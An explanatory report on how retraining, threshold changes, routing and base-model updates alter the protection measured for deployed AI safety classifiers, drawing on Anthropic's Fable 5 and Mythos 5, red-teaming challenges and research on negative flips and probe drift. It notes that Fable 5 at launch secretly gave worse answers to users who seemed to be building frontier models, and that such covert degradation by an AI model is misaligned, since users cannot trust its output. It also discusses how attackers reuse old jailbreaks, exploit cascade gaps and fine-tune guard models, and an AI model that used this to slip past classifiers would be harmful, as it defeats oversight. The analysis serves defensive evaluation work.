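# How updates to deployed safety classifiers affect the evidence that an AI system's safeguards work

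## What does a test of an AI system's safeguards actually measure?

A safety classifier is an automated system that scores requests to an AI model, or the model's answers, for harm and can trigger a block. Most classifiers run as separate programs beside the main model, but some use the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing text. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, use classifiers to withhold help with a few dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. They test the model and its classifiers together before a release and publish the results. After the release, they keep changing the classifiers by retraining them, moving the score that triggers a block, or rewriting the rules for what counts as harmful. Although the model itself often stays the same, the published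 results no longer exactly describe the system in use.

Anthropic released two products on 9 June 2026 that show how much an AI system's safety can depend on its classifiers. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners that defend critical software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report published with the release, describes them as two configurations of one model with the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Fable 5 runs behind classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, for work on building frontier language models, and for distillation, which means copying a model's abilities into a rival. Mythos 5 partners get the model without the cybersecurity classifiers. When one of Fable 5's classifiers fires in the Claude app, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This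 fallback works as a safeguard because, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

One of Anthropic's own tests shows the size of the gap. In it, models tried to turn known crashes in Firefox into working attacks. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 trials, or 88.4%, while Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8%. Fable 5 has Mythos 5's weights and presumably its skill. Anthropic nonetheless concludes that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does, because the classifiers fired consistently across the cyber evaluations. On ExploitBench, a test of attacks on Chrome's engine for running web code, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The claim that Fable 5 is safe to sell to anyone therefore depends largely on its classifiers. If they began to miss such requests,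 Fable 5 would become a much better hacking tool without any change to the model. In September 2026 Anthropic repeated the arrangement with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, keeping most of the blocking rules but allowing some vulnerability discovery.

### The path of one request

Suppose a student pastes a program into the Claude app and asks Fable 5 whether an attacker could break into it.

The basic design of the checks comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). An input classifier scores the request. As the model writes its answer, an output classifier estimates after every token (a word or piece of a word) how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if that score passes a set threshold. Both classifiers are language models trained on artificial examples, which another model wrote from a list of rules called a constitution.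 The constitution names permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted content, such as ways to acquire restricted chemicals. A new rule therefore affects the running classifier only after it is retrained on new examples.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) rearranged the checks to use less compute. A lightweight classifier screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the traffic in one version, to a larger classifier that reads the answer together with the question. The first classifier can tolerate many false alarms because it only escalates exchanges and never refuses them. Fable 5's cyber safeguards use the same arrangement. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic, and a separate language model examines whatever the probe passes on. According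 to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover files, search results and everything else the model reads, as well as the user's messages, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

The response to a flagged question depends on where the student typed it. At launch, the app switched to Opus 4.8 and notified the user. Software that sent the same request through Anthropic's API, the interface for other programs, received a refusal with a reason, unless its developer had set up a fallback.

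The conversation may be reviewed again later. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers the company's protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, describes offline monitoring, in which stronger classifiers look for successful attacks after the fact, when no user is waiting for a reply. Since June 2026 Anthropic has also prompted its newer models to assess a conversation right after they answer, though this check doesn't block anything by itself. On Fable 5, the check finds 78% of the conversations that a heavier classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with 1% false positives, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*.

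Anthropic exempts some customers from the blocking classifiers when their legitimate work requires it, after manually checking that the organisation is genuine, follows its policies and keeps its information secure. An employee of a Mythos 5 partner could have asked the same model the student's question with no cyber classifier active.

### What the tests count

A classifier's operating point is its detection rate and false-positive rate at a given threshold. The detection rate is the share of harmful content that it flags (the rest is the miss rate), and the false-positive rate is the share of benign content that it flags. Anthropic reported both rates for a classifier that it built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to identify conversations about making nuclear weapons. On a few hundred artificial prompts, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged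 none of the benign ones. On real traffic, it then flagged harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. The false-positive rate of zero was correct for the test prompts, but users wrote about things that those prompts had not covered.

Developers often set the false-positive rate first. Cunningham and colleagues set one classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges, and then measured how hard the system was to break.

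Businesses that build on someone else's model can also get a ready-made classifier. A guard model is a language model that its maker has trained or instructed to act as a safety classifier, often for others to run themselves. A moderation endpoint is a hosted service that returns harm scores for content the customer submits. OpenAI's endpoint, described in its developer documentation page *Moderation*, returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, and the customer decides how to use the scores. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service and tells customers that rules based on the scores may need recalibration.

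Testing safeguards with a fixed list of prompts reveals little about how well they hold up against a person who keeps trying. Developers therefore use red-teaming, in which testers try to get past the safeguards so that the developer can measure and fix the weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to extract answers to ten questions about weapons and offered up to $15,000 for success. They were looking for universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that get past the safeguards for most harmful questions in a domain. They focused on these because building a weapon takes many steps, and an untrained person who gets one answer by luck is still stuck on the others. One apparent success was due to a fault in the surrounding software, which had let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier flagged the answer. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this fault, because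 the classifier had worked.

A developer can use such results to build a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report is roughly a safety case. Anthropic argues that someone with basic scientific training would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks, and so would probably need a universal jailbreak. It also argues that such jailbreaks are hard to find and that it can fix most of them quickly. It therefore expects a highly effective, publicly known one to be available on no more than one day in five to ten. The claim that such jailbreaks are hard to find rests on tests of particular classifiers, so it needs new evidence if Anthropic replaces those classifiers.

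### One test, one configuration

A system-level assessment tests the model together with its classifiers, thresholds, routing and access rules, as a user or attacker meets them. Its results hold for one safeguard configuration, meaning the exact versions and settings of all the components running at the time. In its system card, Anthropic notes that classifier configurations differ between products and change on a different schedule from models, so it calls its Fable 5 results a "point-in-time snapshot" from early June 2026. Even within that snapshot, Fable 5 gave harmless responses to 98.51% of harmful requests on the Claude website and to 96.94% through the API, where it ran without the website's system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives its model.

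All of the following can change while the name "Fable 5" stays put:

- The classifier's weights. Retraining replaces them, and it can be quick: in its 2025 report Anthropic put the time to create a new classifier in response to a jailbreak at 30 to 40 minutes, with one to two hours more for evaluation.
- The threshold. Moving it requires no retraining at all.
- The written rules. Anthropic rewrote those behind Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026 and then retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*.
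- The routing. If the lightweight first stage escalates less, the second stage has fewer chances to catch anything, however good it is.
- The fallback model. At launch it was Opus 4.8 for every subject. Anthropic's help page now names Opus 5 for biology and chemistry and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity, so a flagged biology question goes to a different model from the one that answered in June.
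- The list of exempted users. Anthropic announced at launch that selected biology researchers would get Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry classifiers but with the cyber classifiers on, a third configuration of the same weights.
- The product surface, meaning the app, API or other channel through which people reach the model. The August biology update went first to Anthropic's own products, with the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. A surface can also lack a safeguard altogether. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported on a gap of 11 months during which contractors exchanged messages with Anthropic's models without the biology classifiers.

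Testers of a single release may face different configurations. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Participants in Anthropic's public bug bounty, which pays people who find flaws, attacked Opus 4.8 protected by the same classifier but a different probe.

Outsiders can't easily tell when a safety classifier has changed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch and triggered a fallback. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal reply. The writer had no way to tell why. Anthropic may have adjusted a classifier in between, or the exchange may have scored close to the threshold and landed on the other side the next time, since answers vary from one attempt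 to another.

### What happens to the old evidence

Earlier test results may still hold after a classifier is updated. Anthropic turned safeguards off when it measured Mythos 5's skill at attacking Firefox, so changing a classifier can't affect that figure. A new biology classifier shouldn't affect the cyber results either, provided the biology and cyber safeguards share no component.

The evidence may also hold in a weaker form when the new part is similar but not identical to the old one. In its 2025 report, Anthropic relied partly on red-teaming of earlier classifiers it had developed by a similar method. The company warned that the deployed classifiers were smaller, had a lower false-positive target, and were not guaranteed to be equally robust. The earlier red-teaming therefore gives some reason to expect decent protection from the deployed classifiers, but it does not measure that protection.

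An update may also make earlier evidence irrelevant to the claim it supported. At launch, Fable 5 secretly gave worse answers to users who seemed to be developing frontier language models. After an outcry, Anthropic switched within two days to openly falling back to Opus. It also deleted a system card footnote about the model's alignment (how far its behaviour matches its developer's intentions) under the first version of this safeguard, saying the footnote was no longer relevant.

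An update can make old test results obsolete without weakening protection. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the design that Sharma and colleagues had tested, the old results no longer described the system. New tests showed that the replacement flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, where the older design had refused 0.38%, and that it was the most robust of the systems they tested. Without those tests, the protection would have been just as good, but nobody would have had grounds to claim it. An untested update can equally well weaken protection, and nobody can tell from the old figures whether it has.

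Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model release. It announced the August change to Fable 5's biology classifier in a blog post and listed the date on a help page. A shorter document does not prove lighter testing, so comparing the two kinds of update requires knowing whether classifier updates go through the same checks as model updates.

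## How do a new threshold and a retrained classifier change the protection that was measured?

Moving a safety classifier's threshold changes only the cut-off for blocking requests. Each request still gets the same score, but the effect on protection can be large.

### Moving the threshold

In an invented example, a classifier's scores for benign requests follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0, and its scores for harmful requests follow one with a mean of 3. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1. They overlap, so no threshold separates the two groups cleanly. At a threshold of 2.33, the classifier flags 1% of benign requests and about 75% of harmful ones.

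Now suppose users complain about refusals, and the developer cuts the false-positive rate to 0.1%. The threshold has to rise to 3.09, slightly above the average harmful score, so the detection rate falls to about 46%. For any threshold t, the false-positive rate is 1 − Φ(t) and the detection rate is 1 − Φ(t − 3), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Changing the threshold does not affect how well the classifier's scores separate harmful requests from benign ones. A common measure of this separation is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so in this example it is about 0.98 both before and after the change. A developer that published only AUROC could therefore let through twice as many harmful requests as before while the published figure stayed the same.

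How much detection falls when the threshold is raised depends on how far apart the two curves lie. If harmful scores centred on 5, the same change would lower detection only from 99.6% to 97.2%. Attackers try to bring the curves closer together. If they disguise harmful requests so that the scores centre on 2, detection falls from 37% to 14%. A test on undisguised prompts would therefore understate how much the higher threshold reduces detection of a skilled attacker's requests.

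Real scores may not follow bell curves, so a developer has to measure how much protection a new threshold removes on its own classifier. For a fixed list of test prompts, a developer that kept the scores can count how many harmful prompts fall between the old threshold and the new one, without running anything again. Results from human red-teamers are harder to convert, because the testers chose each attempt in response to the blocks they met and would have tried other things if they had met fewer.

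### Eight answers in a row

Someone who wants to build a weapon needs many answers. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an early version of its classifiers, participants had to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. If an attacker must get eight answers past the invented classifier, has one try at each, and getting one answer doesn't change the chance of getting the next, then the chance of getting all eight is the miss rate raised to the eighth power.

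| | Threshold 2.33 | Threshold 3.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign requests flagged | 1% | 0.1% |
| Harmful requests flagged (scores centred on 3) | 75% | 46% |
| Chance that all eight pass | 0.0015% | 0.7% |
| Disguised harmful requests flagged (scores centred on 2) | 37% | 14% |
| Chance that all eight disguised requests pass | 2.4% | 31% |

For undisguised requests, the miss rate roughly doubles, from 25% to 54%, but the chance of getting all eight answers rises more than 400-fold. A change in the miss rate that looks modest can remove most of the protection against a project that needs many answers.

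In practice the misses are not independent. The attacker's real chances may be higher or lower than the table suggests.

An attacker's chances of getting all eight answers are higher if one trick works on many questions, as a universal jailbreak does. In the extreme case, a quarter of all tricks get every question past the lower threshold and the rest get nothing past it. An attacker who picks a trick at random then has a 25% chance of getting all eight answers, and a 54% chance after the threshold rises. Both chances are far higher than they would be if the outcomes for each question were independent, but raising the threshold only about doubles them. The 400-fold increase therefore depends on assuming independence, and is not a general estimate of how much protection is lost when false positives are cut tenfold.

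Retries also help the attacker. Suppose the attacker gets ten independent tries at each question. At the lower threshold, where each try has a 25% chance of passing, the chance of getting all eight answers is about 63%. At the higher one, where each try has a 54% chance of passing, it is over 99%.

Other things work against the attacker. Questions differ in difficulty, and one very hard question can delay the whole project. If the classifier misses four of the questions 45% of the time and the other four 5% of the time, the average miss rate is still 25%, but the chance that all eight pass is about 60 times lower than with eight equal questions. Blocked attempts also leave a record, which the developer may use to ban the account. Answers that get through may also be poor. On seven of the eight questions in Anthropic's challenge, successful jailbreaks contained fewer of the expected technical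 details, on average, than answers from an unguarded model. This was probably partly because participants moved on as soon as an answer reached the passing score.

The challenge results fall between the two extremes. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. If a trick that worked on one question had always worked on the others, all 339 could have finished. The four needed at least 33 hours each by Anthropic's estimate, and the last answer took three hours or more even after they had the other seven. These figures don't give a miss rate, because participants could retry as often as they liked and many may have given up. But they show that getting one answer was a poor predictor of getting all eight, so a developer that moves a threshold can't work out the new risk from the detection rate alone.

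### Why thresholds tend to rise

Benign requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose the invented classifier screens a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Raising the threshold reduces the number of benign requests it wrongly blocks from about 10,000 to about 1,000, but increases the number of harmful requests it misses from 25 to 54.

The developer can detect wrongful blocks more easily than missed harmful requests. Users whose 9,000 requests are no longer blocked could complain, cancel a subscription or post a screenshot, while those who sent the 29 additional harmful requests that now get through have every reason to keep quiet. To count wrongful blocks, staff can review a sample of blocked requests, more than 99% of which are benign at the lower threshold. To count misses, they have to search for rare harmful requests in the huge volume of traffic that the classifier has cleared.

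This gives a commercial developer a steady reason to raise thresholds. Developers rarely publish their thresholds, so it is hard to know how often they do this. In one known case, Anthropic aimed for fewer false positives in its 2025 release than in the classifiers the public had attacked. But after a serious misuse case or a widely shared jailbreak, a developer may well accept more false positives.

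### The same average with different mistakes

Retraining changes the classifier itself and can also change the scale of its scores, so that the old threshold flags a different share of requests. If retraining raised every score of the invented classifier by 0.3, a threshold of 2.33 would flag 2.1% of benign requests instead of 1%, and 83% of harmful ones instead of 75%. The new version would appear to detect harm better, even though it would be no better at telling harmful requests from benign ones. A fair comparison requires adjusting the new threshold first, until both versions have the same false-positive rate.

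A retrained classifier can block the same share of harmful prompts as the old version but miss different ones. If a developer runs both versions on the same 1,000 harmful prompts and each blocks 950, the new version may still miss some prompts that the old one blocked.

| | New version blocks | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version blocks | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| Old version misses | 30 | 20 | 50 |
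| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

A classifier might block 950 of 1,000 harmful prompts, or 95%, both before and after an update. Even so, 30 prompts that the old version blocked could now get through, while the new version catches 30 others that the old one missed. Researchers call the newly missed prompts negative flips and the newly caught ones positive flips. Published averages show only the net change in accuracy, which is zero here because the flips cancel out. With the same two totals, the number of negative flips could be anything from 0 to 50, so the developer has to compare the versions prompt by prompt to find it.

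### What researchers found when they retrained classifiers

The term "negative flip" comes from image recognition. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting values. Both labelled 78.3% of test images correctly, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If the disagreements split evenly, replacing one classifier with the other would cause negative flips on 5.2% of images without improving accuracy. Switching from a much older design to a modern one removed a large share of the errors but still caused negative flips on about 3% of images.

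Language models behave similarly. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), Xie, Lai and colleagues replaced one version of BERT, an early language model, with others on several text classification tasks. On the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, a larger BERT was 0.35 percentage points more accurate, but 2.82% of all test cases were negative flips, which the old model got right and the new one got wrong. That is about eight times the gain. Retraining the same BERT with a new random seed, the number that sets the starting values and the order of the training examples, caused 2.32% negative flips on that task. A later paper, *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022), reports that in some updates up to three in ten of the new model's errors were ones the old model had not made.

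Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained a classifier for toxic text 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed. They kept the 35 versions whose accuracy was close to that of a published model. At least two of the 35 disagreed on about 30% of texts. Swapping one version for another would change fewer verdicts than that, because 35 versions have more chances to disagree than two. In one large dataset, the conflicts affected 38% of statements about race and 20% of statements about men or women. A retrained safety classifier could likewise change little on one subject and a good deal on another, and an overall figure would not show the difference.

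Malware detection is the closest parallel, because there too an adversary is trying to get past the classifier. In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) updated detectors step by step with newer apps. In the worst cases, an updated detector missed 3% to 6% of the malware it had caught before the update. This could happen even when average detection had improved.

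The published evidence on guard models is thinner. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) three of them, each on 2,000 harmless examples of following instructions. Granite Guardian's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 85% to 0%, and WildGuard's fell from 35% to 5%. However, the researchers tested only 20 harmful prompts and identified refusals by searching the output for refusal phrases. Fine-tuning also broke Granite Guardian outright, leaving it producing mostly incoherent text. The training data was general instructions, whereas a developer revising a classifier would normally use examples labelled harmful or benign. The results are a warning to businesses that adapt a guard model to their own field and assume its safety judgements will survive, but they provide little evidence about careful retraining by the original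 developer.

Developers can reduce negative flips. Yan and colleagues trained the new version to imitate the old one's outputs, with extra weight on the cases that the old one had got right. In one experiment, this lowered negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4% and left the error rate almost unchanged. Ghiani and colleagues roughly halved the newly missed malware with the same technique. Xie and colleagues found that a majority vote among five models also helped, though it takes more computation than running one model. None of these methods eliminated negative flips. A developer who wants the new version to drop some of the old one's behaviors also has to decide which ones to preserve.

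### Why a new gap matters more than the average

An attacker who looks for gaps will reuse an approach that works. This means 30 new catches don't cancel out 30 new misses, as they would if people sent harmful requests at random.

Suppose the 1,000 harmful prompts cover 20 jailbreak techniques with 50 prompts each, and the old version missed two or three prompts per technique. If the 30 new misses were spread as evenly, an attacker would gain little. If they all belonged to one technique, such as writing requests in an unusual language, the new version would miss about 32 of that technique's 50 prompts, or 64%. Assuming misses are independent, an attacker who discovered this and tried eight requests once each would have roughly a 3% chance of getting all eight answered, compared with practically zero under the old version. The overall detection rate would still be 95%, and the 30 new catches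 would not stop this attacker.

Old attacks can also start working again. *MADAR* (2025), a paper on malware detection, describes attackers who bring back old malware, or slightly altered copies of it, after an updated detector stops recognizing it. The same could happen with jailbreaks. An attacker who kept failed prompts could run all of them against a new classifier with almost no effort.

The developer can first rerun its saved attacks, but that catches only some of the new gaps. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, studied image classifiers that resist deliberately altered pictures. They attacked the old and new versions separately and looked for pictures where no attack had worked on the old version but at least one worked on the new. They found such pictures even when the new version was more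 robust overall. Because they designed new attacks for each version, they could find gaps that rerunning saved attacks would have missed. For a jailbreak classifier, this would mean having red-teamers develop new attacks against the new version as well as rerunning their old prompts.

Retraining also makes things harder for attackers. The 30 newly caught prompts might include a jailbreak that thousands of people were using, while the 30 newly missed ones might be tricks that nobody has found yet. If the classifier changes every week, attackers have to keep searching for new jailbreaks. Whether an update helps overall depends on which gaps attackers already know about, how quickly they find new ones, and whether the developer finds them first.

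### Anthropic's rapid-response test

When someone reports a new jailbreak, a developer usually wants to retrain quickly. Anthropic tested how well that works, using about 16,000 prompts that red-teamers had written against an earlier classifier. It split the prompts in half by date, had language models write variations on the jailbreaks in the earlier half, trained a new classifier on those variations, and tested it on the later half.

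The share of later attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false positive rate on GPQA-bio, a set of difficult but legitimate biology questions, rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expected that more harmless biology examples in the training data would fix this. Training and evaluation together took less than three hours, although deploying a new classifier could take days.

The classifier seems to have improved mostly by learning about the attacks rather than by becoming stricter. Under the bell curves from the start of this section, a lower threshold alone would have had to raise false positives on GPQA-bio to about 66% to achieve the same fall in successful attacks. They actually rose by 3.6 percentage points. The 66% figure is a rough estimate that depends on the shape of the curves, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that learning accounts for most of the improvement.

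Anthropic did not publish a count of the negative flips, but the test also limits how many there could have been. Only 0.53% of the later attacks succeeded against the new classifier, so if the half contained about 8,000 prompts, the new classifier could have newly missed at most about 42. This limit applies only to attacks like those in the test.

This result is limited because the later attacks came from the same red-teaming exercise as the earlier ones and were written to beat the old classifier. The attackers had no chance to study the new one and adapt. The result is good evidence that retraining stops variations on known jailbreaks, but much weaker evidence about what happens when attackers start work on the new version. Anthropic expected some future attacks to get around this kind of repair entirely.

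### A guard model that is retrained for each new threat

Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, has made retraining a routine part of operating its product. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company updated a small guard model six times between April and June 2026. Each update began when the company's security staff confirmed a threat that the current version was missing. Some threats were familiar harmful requests in a new form, such as classical Chinese. Others involved subjects that the guard model had never learned to flag, such as help with gambling.

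One round works as follows:

1. Staff describe the threat and supply at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours.
2. Language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful and half benign. For a new subject, the benign ones stay close to the topic, so that the guard model learns to flag help with gambling without flagging every mention of it.
3. The system checks the labels and runs the current guard model on each example eight times. It keeps every example that the model gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some of the easy ones.
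4. It trains a fresh version from the original base model, using the new examples together with all the training data kept from earlier rounds.
5. It tests the result on the new threat and on the earlier ones.

The tests use F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only when a classifier catches most harmful content and most of what it flags is harmful. A new version goes into service if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and no earlier threat's score has fallen by more than five points. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates new training data. In the remaining cases, the system runs an extra round of training aimed at the model's errors. After two failures, a person takes over.

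The table gives the scores for each version. The last column gives scores on a public benchmark for general content moderation, which was not part of the check on earlier threats.

| Version | Threat added | Score on that threat, before and after | Score on classical Chinese | General moderation benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | none | – | 72.7 | 77.0 |
| v1 | classical Chinese | 72.7 → 96.7 | 96.7 | 77.3 |
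| v2 | false claims about national territory | 24.6 → 99.0 | 96.1 | 78.2 |
| v3 | false claims that could cause physical harm | 70.0 → 99.2 | 95.6 | 77.8 |
| v4 | help with gambling | 60.0 → 98.6 | 95.2 | 73.8 |
| v5 | role-play disguises | 87.3 → 98.4 | 96.4 | 77.0 |
| v6 | requests hidden in mathematical symbols | 68.7 → 97.0 | 96.2 | 76.8 |

Each update fixed the threat it targeted, and the first fix still worked after five later updates. A round took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 for Sangfor's older manual process. Over the two months, the system dealt with 14 of the 15 threats Sangfor used it on. The exception was an attack in a language that the models writing the training data handled poorly. The figures are the company's own, though Ming and colleagues released their test sets and also tried attacks from published research that had not been used in training.

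Keeping all the old data seems to have prevented the guard model from forgetting whole categories of threat, but it doesn't prevent negative flips on individual prompts. Each version starts again from the base model, and Yan and colleagues found that two training runs on identical data can reach the same accuracy with different mistakes. Ming and colleagues report a score for each threat but not the number of flips.

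The five-point allowance has another weakness, because the system compares each new version only with the one it replaces. The score for a threat could fall four points in each of six updates, 24 in all, without ever failing the check. Nothing close to that happened here, but the score on a set of classical-Chinese attacks from published research fell from 97.3 to 93.1 over two updates, each within the allowance. Also comparing each version with the best earlier score would catch cumulative losses larger than the allowance. The general benchmark's four-point drop at v4, most of which v5 recovered, shows that a repair on one subject can coincide with a loss elsewhere.

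A classifier can also have a fairly good F1 score at a bad operating point. On role-play prompts, v0 scored 84 because it caught 97% of the harmful ones. It also flagged 67% of the benign ones, so using it would have blocked most harmless role-play. By v5, the false-positive rate on these prompts had fallen to 1.7%, and detection was still near 98%.

Other ways of updating a guard model make different trade-offs. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a system that looks for unfamiliar jailbreaks and makes a smaller adjustment to the existing guard model instead of training a new one. Its developers retested it on the original kinds of prompts after each adjustment and found little forgetting. When Ming and colleagues tried it on Sangfor's threats, it did fairly well on disguised requests but scored only 18.8 on false claims about national territory. Those requests looked like ordinary text, so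 the system never detected a need to update.

### When one classifier depends on another

Most deployed systems have several classifiers, and an update to one can change how much the others contribute. Suppose an input classifier and an output classifier can each block an exchange, and each misses 100 of the same 1,000 harmful requests. If only 10 requests escape both, the system misses 1%. The developer then retrains the output classifier, and the new version also misses 100, but 60 of them are requests that the input classifier misses too. The system now misses 6%, even though the output classifier's detection rate is the same and the input classifier has not changed. This could happen if the developer trained the new version on the same examples as the input classifier, so that both miss the same kinds of requests.

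In a two-stage cascade, a cheap classifier escalates suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. This design is more fragile because the second stage doesn't receive the exchanges that the first one clears. If the first stage escalates 95% of harmful requests and the second blocks 90% of those, the system stops 85.5%. If the developer then raises the first stage's threshold to save computing costs, and it escalates only 80%, the system stops 72%, and even a perfect second stage couldn't raise that above 80%.

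Developers have a reason to make such a change. The second stage uses more compute than the first, and in a design like Constitutional Classifiers++ the first stage determines how often the second runs. Users would notice only fewer refusals. The second stage's results might even improve, since the requests that no longer reach it are probably the subtler ones. A developer who tested that stage alone would conclude that protection was at least as good as before.

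The gap can also persist through later retraining. If the developer collects new training examples only from exchanges that the second stage reviewed, they will not include the requests that the first stage wrongly cleared. Sangfor's system partly avoids this problem by looking through its guard model's traffic for clusters of conversations unlike anything in the training data, and passing clusters of 30 or more conversations to its staff. A developer with a cascade could similarly send a random sample of cleared requests to the second stage, both to estimate what the first stage misses and to collect examples for retraining it.

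## Can the protection change when nobody has edited the classifier?

A safety classifier can block more or less than it did in testing even if nobody has changed its weights or threshold. Its outputs also depend on its inputs, which change when the developer updates the main model, launches a new product or lets users upload longer files. Researchers have studied this most closely in activation probes, because an update to the main model can change all of a probe's inputs.

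### How a model update reaches a probe

A simple probe scores a request in five steps:

1. The main model processes the request. At each of its layers, it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, the activations.
2. The probe takes the activations from one chosen layer and averages them over the tokens.
3. It rescales each number, using the mean and standard deviation which that number had on the training prompts.
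4. It multiplies each rescaled number by a learned weight and adds up the results, plus a constant. In symbols, the score is w · z + b, where z is the list of rescaled numbers, w the list of weights and b the constant.
5. It flags the request if the score reaches the threshold.

The developer chooses the probe's layer, weights and threshold using one version of the model. After an update to the model, the same request produces different activations, and the probe applies its old weights to them. A classifier that reads only the text of a request doesn't have this problem, since the text is the same whichever model receives it.

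In the simplest case, the update adds the same amount to every score. The invented classifier from earlier has a threshold of 2.33, with benign scores centred on 0 and harmful scores centred on 3.

| | Before the update | Every score rises by 1 | Every score falls by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign requests flagged | 1% | 9.2% | 0.04% |
| Harmful requests flagged | 75% | 95% | 37% |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

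AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same number to all of them doesn't change it. A developer who checked AUROC after the update would find nothing wrong, whether the scores had risen or fallen. Complaints about refusals would soon reveal a rise in the scores, but a fall could go unnoticed while the classifier missed most harmful requests.

### What happened in 16 model updates

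Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how often this happens using pairs of public language models, each consisting of an older model and its successor. They trained probes on the older model, set the threshold so that the probes flagged 1% of benign prompts, and then ran the same probes with the same threshold on the newer model. They counted a probe as damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubled or fell to half or less. They tested 16 updates, two of them on two sets of prompts, for a total of 18 test cases.

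The first phase of the work covered seven updates. Six turned a base model, which only continues text, into a model that follows instructions, and the seventh was the step from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, both base models. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine cases in this phase. The second phase covered nine updates, nearly all to models that already followed instructions. In that phase, the rate doubled in two cases, fell by more than half in one and stayed within a factor of two in six.

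The table shows six of the 18 cases. The second column gives the ratio of the new rate to the old rate, averaged over many random splits of the prompts.

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruction-following | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruction-following | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
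| Llama 3 8B to 3.1, base models | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1, instruction-following | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73% → 74% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The largest rise came with the first Mistral update, which took the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC fell by 0.0058 in that case and did not change by more than that in any of the 18 cases. At one middle layer, the probe went from flagging 5% of harmless but alarming-sounding questions, such as how to kill a Python process, to flagging 48%.

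The last row is more worrying for safety. The probe flagged fewer benign prompts than before, but it also caught only half as many harmful ones. This is the only such case among the 18, and Shire and Kim warn against generalizing from it.

The difference between the phases is hard to interpret. In the first phase the models received the prompts as raw text, and in the second nearly all received them in their normal chat format. The prompts and the averaging method also changed. So the results don't establish that updating a model that already follows instructions is safer for its probe. *The Base Case* (2026), an anonymous submission described by Shire and Kim, does point that way. It tested probes carried across training stages of two open models, OLMo-3 and Apertus, with a target of 5%. It too reports that rankings survived while the threshold drifted, and that updating an already trained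 assistant moved the threshold less than updating a base model.

The change in the study most like a product update is a new version of an instruction-following model. The second phase included four of these. In two of them the false-positive rate changed by a factor of two or more, though in one of those two the standard text placed before each prompt also changed. Four cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that after a routine version change, a threshold can stop giving the false-positive rate it was set to give.

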